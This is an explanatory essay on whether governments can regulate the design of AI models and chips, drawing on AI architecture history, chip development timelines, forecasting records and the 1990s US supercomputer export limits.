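# Can Regulators Constrain the Design of Future AI Models and Chips?

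## What constraining the design of AI models and chips would mean

Laws on artificial intelligence mostly govern its use, such as whether an employer may screen job applicants with it or whether a car may drive itself on a public road. A design rule limits how a developer may build a model, or what a company may put into the chips that run models, before anyone has used either. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and lawmakers and researchers have proposed rules that would constrain the design of chips and models more directly. Whether such rules can work depends a good deal on engineering, particularly what there is to regulate in a model or chip and how quickly designers can change it.

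### Models

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the numbers, while people choose the procedure. The model's architecture is the structure of that procedure, meaning what its parts compute and how they connect. Two models with the same number of weights, trained on the same text, have different architectures if one passes each layer's result only to the next layer and the other lets some results skip layers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) includes in design not only architecture but also the choice of data and training method, down to how many times the model goes over each item.

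Most large language models descend from the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a mechanism called attention calculates how much the other tokens matter to it and mixes in information from them accordingly. In "Maria put the cake in the oven and forgot it", the position of "it" can draw heavily on "cake" and hardly at all on "Maria". As Sastry and colleagues point out, the transformer let developers turn data and computing power into capable models much more efficiently, yet its inventors used about as much of both as earlier researchers had. Monitoring computing power would therefore not have detected what is probably the most important design change in recent AI.

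In a mixture of experts, a variation on this, the designer splits some layers into parallel blocks, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for any one token. It needs as much memory as any other trillion-parameter model, but each token takes roughly as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model a twentieth of the size. A rule that counted parameters and a rule that counted operations would treat this model very differently.

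### Chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for matrix arithmetic, the multiplying and adding of large grids of numbers that makes up most of a neural network's computation. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. According to an introductory article by AI Safety Fundamentals, a course provider, training GPT-3, a precursor of ChatGPT, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. One chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nine and a half years to do that, while a thousand such chips sharing the work perfectly would need three and a half days.

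Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), about OpenAI's first chip for running finished models, explains that arithmetic is the main limit while a model processes a prompt, and memory bandwidth is the main limit while it writes the answer. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give the chip's memory bandwidth as 15.4 terabytes a second. If the chip must read 154 gigabytes of weights for every token, it can give a single user at most about 100 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic.

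Interconnect, the set of links through which chips in a cluster exchange data, is slower still. Jalapeño's links to other chips in the same rack carry 600 gigabytes a second, about a twenty-fifth of its memory bandwidth. This matters a lot for a mixture of experts spread over many chips, since each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues (2026), in *Coco*, describe a software assistant for the engineers who design Google's TPUs. In one exercise they simulated such a model, split up the same way each time, on two wiring layouts: a torus, in which each chip connects to its neighbours in a wrapped-around grid, and a newer layout with fully connected groups of chips. With the newer layout the bottleneck moved from the network to the arithmetic, so a regulator who measured only the speed of individual chips would have missed the difference.

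The value of a chip feature also depends on the model. In another simulation, Kushnir and colleagues found that tripling a TPU's on-chip memory, from 128 to 384 megabytes, helped mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 64 experts when the response had to come in under two seconds. Outside that range, the benefit disappeared. Engineers use the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea in AI research succeeds partly because it happens to suit the available chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, treats this as a problem to correct. A regulator might see it as a way to influence models through chips, but chips constrain models only loosely. Within two months, OpenAI had three models running at high performance on Jalapeño that had not been part of its production plans for the chip.

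### How long a design takes

Developers change a model's architecture by editing source code. According to *Beyond Moore's Law*, machine-learning algorithms change in "mere weeks or months", while hardware takes two to three years. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, and it leaves out the full-scale training run that shows whether a new architecture is any good, which can take a month or more. But it fits with Kushnir and colleagues' report that chip designers' assumptions about models change every quarter at Google.

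A laboratory can also keep a design change secret. When a company offers a model over the internet, the code and weights stay on its own servers, and customers learn little about the architecture from the model's answers. Unless the company publishes the design or someone leaks it, a regulator has no obvious way of knowing that it has changed.

Chips take longer to develop than models and involve more companies. A designer such as Nvidia or Google first uses simulations to settle the specification. A new generation commits billions of dollars years before deployment, according to Kushnir and colleagues. Engineers then work out the circuits and check them exhaustively. At "tape-out" they send the finished design to the manufacturer, called a foundry, which makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuits. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, puts the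 cost of one mask set for a leading-edge process at more than $30 million. A software patch can't fix a bug in silicon. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis in *The EDA Primer*, and each revision needs new masks and adds months.

Manufacturing takes months too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the main die of an AI chip about 16 weeks before shipment. About eight weeks before shipment, a step called advanced packaging joins the die to stacks of high-speed memory from makers such as Samsung and Micron. One foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, has about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication.

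Estimates of the whole design period vary with the starting point. Tom's Hardware, in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, gives one and a half to two years for a specialised chip designed from scratch. In April 2025, the trade publication DIGITIMES reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had spoken of two years or more, and of Google's aim to cut this to six to nine months with AI tools. OpenAI (2026) gave a figure within that range when it unveiled Jalapeño in June, reporting nine months from initial design to tape-out. But Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. They expect most of the output at the end of 2027, which would put volume production about three and a half years after design work began, on a project that both OpenAI and outside analysts consider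 extraordinarily fast.

Chip design will probably keep getting faster. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, an AI agent produced an accelerator design in 80 hours, though the design was for an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that engineers use to test circuits without going to a foundry. TSMC has cut the development cycle for its advanced packaging from two years per generation to one, according to the market researcher TrendForce. Making masks, fabricating chips and increasing production still take time. A regulator who talks to chip companies can hope for a year or more of warning before a new design is in wide use, but may get only a few weeks' warning, or none, for a new model architecture.

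### Three instruments and four tests

A government can constrain design in three ways. A threshold rule applies once a measured quantity passes a set level. For example, a developer might have to report any training run above a certain number of operations, or an exporter might need a licence for any chip above a certain speed. Sastry and colleagues also discuss physically limiting the links between chips to cap how much computing power anyone can combine. A required function is a feature that the product must contain, such as a means for a chip to report its location. A design prohibition bans a certain kind of model, chip or line of research.

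Each of these constraints works only if regulators can define its target, someone can observe that target, officials can update the rule as fast as designs change, and someone can compel compliance.

Regulators can define a technology most easily when they can count something about it. Sastry and colleagues single out computing power as an object of regulation partly because officials can measure it, and operations per second make a reasonably clear legal category. "Transformer" is a less clear category, because a developer could keep attention in one layer out of eight, use something else in the other seven, and dispute for years whether the model is a transformer.

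Outsiders can fairly easily observe that computing power exists, but a model's design is almost impossible to observe without the developer's cooperation. Sastry and colleagues call large-scale AI computing detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, denies that AI has any detectable signature and says that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks from outside exactly like running a weather forecast. They can both be right, because an outsider can find a large data centre but cannot tell what is running in it, let alone with which architecture, and a modest training run does not stand out at all.

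The need to update thresholds gets less attention than it deserves. AI Safety Fundamentals cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given accuracy in image recognition has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2015. At that rate, a threshold set to catch a certain capability would be almost 16 times too high after three years, even if nobody had tried to evade it. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the weaknesses of their own approach and recommend that governments periodically revisit the controlled technologies. Deciding how often to do this, and who would do it, is harder.

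Compulsion is easier with chips than with algorithms, because a seller can withhold a chip but anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds. Only a handful of firms make advanced chips, which also gives a few governments leverage that they lack over software. Koonin adds that a laboratory that found its supervisors intolerable could move abroad or release its models openly, whereas a bank cannot leave the system that gives it a charter and deposit insurance. This probably understates how hard it is to relocate a company that depends on enormous data centres, but it holds for an algorithm on its own.

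### The Collingridge dilemma and the case for neutral rules

Other technologies pose the same timing problem. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then companies have invested in the technology, and people have arranged their lives around it.

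Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse cheaply if they proved wrong, which meant keeping several options open and avoiding large sunk costs. He did not conclude that control was hopeless or that better prediction was the answer. He identified long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as marks of an inflexible technology. Accelerators fit that description rather well. If a law required a function in every chip and the function proved useless or harmful, correcting it in hardware could take years. A mistaken rule about model architecture would be quicker to undo, unless the industry had already built its software and chips around it.

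Experience since 1980 is more encouraging than the dilemma alone suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, cites civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power as successes. Engineers in both fields did not fully understand how disasters could happen, but they built in layers of redundancy, and technically competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or highly standardised equipment. The article places "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases. Chip manufacturing resembles the successes in some ways, since it is concentrated in a few enormous plants, but research on algorithms looks much more like a hard case.

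The usual reply is to regulate outcomes instead of design. A technology-neutral rule sets a required result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. For example, a government can limit a car's exhaust emissions without requiring a catalytic converter. Such a rule does not go out of date when someone replaces the transformer architecture. Officials do not need to understand the replacement, and they do not lock an inferior design into law. Koonin similarly separates the use of AI from its development. He writes that rules on its use in hiring, lending or medicine are feasible and already exist, but that no country on its own can constrain what developers around the world build.

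For most everyday harms this seems right, but people who still want design rules tend to worry about other harms. When regulators target outcomes, controls usually come after the damage, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this pattern as a success only where nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible loss in the meantime. Someone who thinks an AI system could cause a catastrophe will not want to wait for the evidence. Koonin himself doubts that the obvious compromise, formal safety tests of the finished model before release, would be effective, given the breadth of the risks and the many ways of using a model. He also concedes that frontier systems do things their builders do not fully understand. If nobody can reliably measure the outcome in advance, a rule about something inspectors can check, such as a feature of a chip, becomes more appealing.

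Speed is the other reason. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI argue in *Radical Optionality* that AI systems already write much of the code for their successors, and that the resulting acceleration makes AI harder to govern. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. They were asking for the means to slow development, not for a particular design rule, but both kinds of limit apply before the outcome is known. LawAI recommends "radical optionality", meaning policy that preserves flexibility while the direction of AI remains uncertain, which is close to Collingridge's own remedy. A design rule fits that advice poorly, because regulators must commit early to a view of which designs will matter.

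## How well AI architectures have been forecast

Researchers often predict that something will replace the transformer, but they seldom give a date. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that "there is another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. An LSTM, the leading design for text before 2017, reads one token at a time and carries a numerical summary forward. Altman set no deadline, so nobody can show that he was wrong. In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, and Sasha Rush, then at Cornell Tech and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, made a bet with a deadline.

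### The transformer wager

Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027, for most language-processing tasks that have a benchmark, "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position". Rush bet against it. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the outcome, reproduces the proposition, which does not define "Transformer-like".

Rush was interested in S4, a state-space model. Like an LSTM, a state-space model carries forward a summary of fixed size, while a transformer looks back at every earlier token. But he told Stanford's CS224U podcast (2022) that he expected to lose the bet. He had just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing important was different and that code from 2017 would still roughly work. He said that anyone training a very large model has to plan years ahead and collect the computing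 power, and so will not risk major changes. He described the bet as being as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

According to TubeGraph's summary of Redpoint's interview *Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures are Unlikely*, Frankle thinks that good architectures take roughly a generation to find, and that science moves in big leaps with long periods of consolidation between them. He acknowledged that researchers could have put the same effort into scaling LSTMs, and said it was unclear whether transformers are fundamentally better.

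Forecasts on the bet have differed by more than one would expect. The yes side stood at 64% on Manifold in April 2026, while a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) stood at 98% in November 2025, with 19 forecasters. The different dates and the small number of participants may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from differences in how the questions are worded.

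On Manifold, one trader asked whether mixtures of experts counted, and another reported that Rush had said they do as long as the experts are transformers. Someone else asked about hybrids, but neither party ruled on them. In 2022, Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

### Hybrid models

The question about hybrids has since become the important one. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because an attention layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. For every earlier token *i*, the layer stores two lists of numbers, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. The new token supplies a query *q*, and the layer adds up the values, weighting each by an amount that depends on the exponential of *q·kᵢ*.

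If a designer drops the exponential and uses *q·kᵢ* itself as the weight, the sum Σ*vᵢ*(*kᵢ·q*) equals (Σ*vᵢkᵢ*ᵀ)*q*. The part in brackets is a single matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the text, so the layer can update it at each token and discard the individual keys and values. Engineers call this linear attention, but it is also a recurrent network, like the LSTM. The same layer can therefore be classed as a kind of attention or as a rival to it, depending on how one writes the formula.

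A memory of fixed size loses detail, so most designers keep some full attention for exact recall. *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, lists several such hybrids, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, IBM's Granite 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano from 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 from 2026. Granite and Nemotron use Mamba, a state-space design, while the Qwen and Kimi models use variants of linear attention that partly erase an old entry before writing a new one.

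*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reported the first hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. The research institute Ai2 (2026) ran the cleanest test, since its Olmo Hybrid is almost identical to its earlier Olmo 3 apart from the architecture. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. Ai2 used three recurrent layers for each attention layer and found that the advantage held from one billion to seven billion parameters.

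Later stages of training went less well. Interconnects, whose author worked on the model, reports that the model gained knowledge but got worse at extended reasoning. The available software ran the new layers so inefficiently that reinforcement learning took more computing power than it did for the ordinary model. He expected engineers to need another three to six months to fix this.

In July 2026 Moonshot released a much larger hybrid, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Moonshot had published the Kimi Linear paper nine months earlier, so anyone who read and believed it could have anticipated K3's design. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same model with further training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

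K3.1 Pro came close to winning the bet for Rush, at least on a generous reading. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But newer closed models soon moved ahead. By 3 December it was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

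With less than four weeks left in the bet, the leading models are closed, and their developers do not publish the architectures. In March, Interconnects guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three leading closed model families used recurrent layers. If none does, Frankle wins outright. If one does, he probably still wins, since a model that keeps attention in every fourth layer is "Transformer-like" in ordinary English. If a statute used the same wording, a court would have to decide whether it covered such a model.

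Earlier forecasters had mostly imagined that a new architecture would replace the transformer. After state-space models excited researchers at a conference, Palazzolo asked in *Could State Space Models Kill Large Language Models?* whether transformers would soon fall out of favour. State-space layers did spread, but within models that also contain attention.

### Forecasts of quantities

Forecasts of quantities have a better record than forecasts of which designs will be used. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, and it did so for decades. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) places its economic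 model in a long tradition of forecasting AI from computing power, which goes back to estimates of when machines would match the human brain.

Progress in algorithms can look smooth as well. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace that compared several fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over years. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. Grace warned that these figures were optimistic, partly because people tend to measure problems where progress is fast.

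In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a November 2026 *New Yorker* article that counts this among his correct forecasts.

Overall measures such as computing power and efficiency are easier to forecast than architectures because they combine many people's work, so their trends can continue whichever idea succeeds. Companies also plan their budgets around these trends, which helps to keep them going. Forecasting an architecture requires picking the idea that will succeed. This favours threshold rules, though regulators who correctly forecast training compute in 2027 still will not know what developers will do with it.

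### Three changes in how models work

Few people foresaw the transformer. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014, but most did not expect it to work alone. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, suspected that it would, though his father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical. The inventors' 2017 paper mentioned plans to extend the design to images, audio and video. Rush, who ran a translation project and wrote a popular line-by-line guide to the paper, told the CS224U podcast that the transformer's value for translation was obvious right away. He said he did not think he could have foreseen its importance for the rest of machine learning.

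Mixture of experts had a much longer history. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the idea in 1991. In January 2017, months before the transformer appeared, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google described a recurrent version with up to 137 billion parameters. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote in October 2021 that future models would be sparse, using only the parts relevant to a task. This was a good public forecast, but PaLM, Google's flagship model of the following April, still used all its parameters for every token. The design became common among open models only after the French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023. According to the Kimi launch announcement, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. An official could have followed the technique for decades without knowing when to write a rule for it.

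People foresaw reasoning models somewhat more clearly. These models use extra computing power to work through a problem before they answer. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones found that in the board game Hex, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much computation during play. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that relied on computation during play, joined OpenAI in July 2023 and wrote publicly about finding a general version of the method. He suggested that answers might cost a thousand times more, but that people would pay that for a new cancer drug. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that fairly small changes in training might let models think for far longer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September.

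Brown worked at OpenAI and Aschenbrenner had recently left, so their forecasts may reflect inside access more than foresight. Reasoning models also required no new architecture, because developers can train an existing transformer to reason at length. A rule that defined its target by the model's structure would not have distinguished reasoning models from earlier ones.

### A few large changes

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that progress did not come from many small improvements. If it had, a regulator could have missed most of them without much consequence. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the changes responsible.

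They first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most removals less than doubled the computing power needed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested improvements, the total reduction at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

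Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. With *C* training operations, the avoidable part of the error was roughly proportional to *C*⁻ᵃ for LSTMs and *C*⁻ᵇ for transformers, with *b* larger than *a*. To match an LSTM trained with *C* operations, a transformer needs a number proportional to *C*^(*a*/*b*). The transformer's advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's operations to its own, therefore grows as *C*^(1−*a*/*b*). They estimated this ratio at about 77 for the training runs of 2017 and 352 for those of 2023.

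The other large gain came from a change in how developers divided computing power between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in computing power to train larger models. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that developers should increase data and model size in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change contributed a further factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and the change in dividing computing power together account for 88%.

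The exact figures are uncertain. The 352 figure is extrapolated a very long way from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so a small error in either exponent would change it a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, which recalls Frankle's alternative history. Their total falls short of the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Still, the finding that gains were concentrated would hold even with fairly large errors, since no other change they examined produced a gain close to the transformer's.

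Regulators may need to watch only a few designs, but a design whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better. Only a laboratory with a lot of computing power could discover such an algorithm, and the laboratory would have no reason to announce the discovery. Also, one of the two large changes did not alter the architecture.

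They add that limits on computing power, including regulatory ones, might slow the discovery of better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* accepts their evidence but explains it differently. Perhaps researchers found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were scaling up, and would have found different ones if computing power had not grown. In that case, a cap on computing power would redirect research as well as slow it, and past progress would be a poor guide to future progress.

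### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which architectures succeed. Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* and counts software as well as chips among its causes. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to them. The field took off only after researchers began using graphics chips developed for video games. Hooker expects specialised chips to make it increasingly costly to pursue unconventional approaches.

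Rush described the same loop in 2022, in which companies build the transformer into hardware because it works, and this makes every alternative harder to explore. *Beyond Moore's Law* names text diffusion as an approach that might suffer. In text diffusion, a model refines a whole passage instead of writing one token after another.

In June 2024 Etched, a Californian start-up, announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer architecture built into its circuits. Giving up flexibility leaves more of the chip for arithmetic, and Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would produce more than 500,000 tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model. It also said that Sohu could not run recurrent networks. Its chief executive, Gavin Uberti, said that the company would die if transformers went away. Transformers are still in use, but three of every four attention layers in Kimi K3 are recurrent,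 so a chip as rigid as the one Etched announced could not run those layers.

Algorithms also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse (2023)* points out that researchers can create a market for hardware that is not yet widely available by writing algorithms for it. Number formats are an example of algorithms and hardware adapting to each other. Halving the number of bits in each number lets a chip do roughly twice as many operations a second and halves the data it has to move. Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, ran models with 8-bit integers. Nvidia added support for 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2022 and for 4-bit ones in its Blackwell generation, announced in 2024.

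Four bits can represent only 16 values, so language models that use 4-bit numbers usually give each small block of them a shared scale factor, which lets the 16 values cover whatever range the block needs. A group of companies including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft published a common standard for this in September 2023. Kimi K3 stores its weights in the standard's 4-bit format and uses 8 bits for intermediate results, which Moonshot says it chose for broad hardware compatibility. Outsiders could therefore read about this design change almost three years before a leading open model depended on it. However, a format may not succeed even if chips support it. Nvidia's 2020 generation of chips could multiply 4-bit integers, but the company dropped the feature from the next generation.

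### How far ahead chips are predictable

The best argument for forecasting hardware is that chips take a long time to develop, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on a specification cannot easily start again. In March 2025, Nvidia publicly named its planned chip generations through 2028. A feature absent from every chip now in development will probably not be in wide use two years from now, whatever happens in AI research.

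The chip industry has made forecasts over longer periods. From the 1990s until 2016, it maintained the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which hundreds of engineers projected what chips would need to achieve over the next 15 years. The 2001 edition projected that clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, would reach about 4 gigahertz in 2004, 6.7 in 2007 and almost 29 in 2016.

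The first of these projections was close. Intel's fastest processor at the end of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, but then the trend stopped. A chip's power consumption rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and for decades engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. By the mid-2000s they could not lower it much further without the transistors leaking too much current, so a faster clock meant more heat. Intel cancelled its planned successor to the Pentium 4 in 2004, and its fastest desktop chips of 2016 ran at a little over 4 gigahertz.

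The number of transistors kept growing, and designers used the extra ones to put several processor cores on one chip. The roadmap was roughly right about how much circuitry engineers would have but wrong about how they would use it. Although it forecast a quantity, it depended on an assumption about design that nobody had reason to question until it failed.

The 2004 figure supports the case for predicting chips two or three years ahead. Predicting the models that will run on them is harder, as OpenAI's unplanned models on Jalapeño showed. A rule meant to constrain future chips also has to outlast the products already in development. An official who relied on the 2001 roadmap would have done well with a three-year rule, but would have been wrong by a factor of about seven when setting a clock-speed limit for 2016.

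## Supercomputer speed limits and the Clipper chip in the 1990s

From 1991, the United States limited the speed of computers that companies could sell to countries such as China or Russia without a licence from the Commerce Department. Officials wanted to keep foreign governments from using American machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes or simulate battles. In 1993 the government also tried to get a particular function built into hardware with its Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but gave the police a way to listen.

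### How MTOPS worked

The department measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter calculated the maximum number of arithmetic operations each processor could complete per second, then multiplied it by 1/3 + *w*/96, where *w* is the word length, the number of bits in each number. The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. If several processors shared one memory, the exporter counted the fastest in full and each of the others at 75%. Eight 64-bit processors that each performed a billion operations a second came to 1,000 × (1 + 7 × 0.75), or 6,250 MTOPS. Current export limits on AI chips also scale speed by the length of the numbers.

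The resulting rating was a theoretical peak. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, points out that this rating indicates a computer's raw speed but not how fast it will run a given program. The choice was deliberate. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, explains that such a rating has to be a single number that is easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. A test on real programs would have been more accurate, but its result would have changed with the software.

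### A limit that doubled every year

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while those in Iran or Libya could get essentially nothing. Most of the argument was about a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. In the table, the first two figures are the official definition of a high-performance computer, and the others are the licence thresholds for civilian buyers in that group.

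| Date of change | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year on average. Between August 2000 and January 2002 it rose nearly sevenfold, much faster than chips improved.

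A Stanford team set out three conditions for such a limit in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). There must be important military problems that require fast computers to solve properly, hostile countries able to work on those problems, and some feature of the machines that makes control possible. The threshold must therefore be high enough that officials can keep track of the machines above it, and low enough to cover the ones that matter for weapons.

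The team's earlier study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), had concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. The government based its 1996 thresholds largely on this conclusion, but GAO found no data behind it. The study assumed that a computer became uncontrollable two years after it went on open sale, because owners would by then be replacing it and the maker would lose track of the old one. It did not estimate what tracking would cost. GAO also found that the main foreign competitors were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar controls, so China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The United States may have given up some of its leverage before it had to. Computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to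 42 in 1997.

After that, officials mostly set the limit by asking what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. They were looking about six months ahead, well within the two or three years over which chips are fairly predictable.

Forecasting even six months ahead proved difficult. The government justified the January 2002 increase in the speed limit by saying that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would reach about 190,000 MTOPS. The forecast came from the industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase. For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted the ten companies. By May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making such a server, and several of the others had no plans to.

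Commercial computer speeds were also the wrong measure of military danger, because the speed needed to simulate a warhead does not rise when faster computers go on sale. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the speed that mass-produced processors later reached. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report to Congress justifying that threshold covered only 22 of them. Each increase in the threshold kept the number of licences manageable but exempted more machines with known military uses.

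Congress had tried to slow this down. Under a law of November 1997, exporters had to tell the Commerce Department about planned sales of computers above a certain speed, and four departments had ten days to object. The president could raise this notification level only by justifying the change in writing and then waiting six months. The wait gave Congress time to object, but GAO criticised the justifications in 2000, 2002 and 2006 for largely the same omissions.

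### Clusters and inspections

A foreign laboratory could also get round the limit legally by building a cluster, a network of ordinary computers that divide a problem among themselves. GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) found that exporters needed licences for single machines above 28,000 MTOPS, while clusters of uncontrolled machines had reached about 70,000. A research centre in India, a country subject to the limit, had built a cluster. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, clustering added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers, and the necessary software was widely available.

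Clusters were not as good as the comparison suggests. Livermore said they achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that running a cluster was harder than building one. Some problems do not divide into parts that separate computers can work on at once. GAO itself warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, because this leaves out the time they spend distributing work and exchanging results. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone supercomputers. The State Department nevertheless told GAO the following year that clusters had made effective control impossible. It was probably right about problems that divide easily, but the limit on single machines could still make a difference for the rest.

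The experts whom GAO consulted also considered MTOPS an outdated measure of a single machine. It depended heavily on clock rate and did not account for memory retrieval times or the speed of internal connections, which mattered more and more in new processor designs. In December 1997, a meeting of officials, manufacturers and academics found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The participants still considered MTOPS usable for a single processor, but advised reviewing any such measure every two years.

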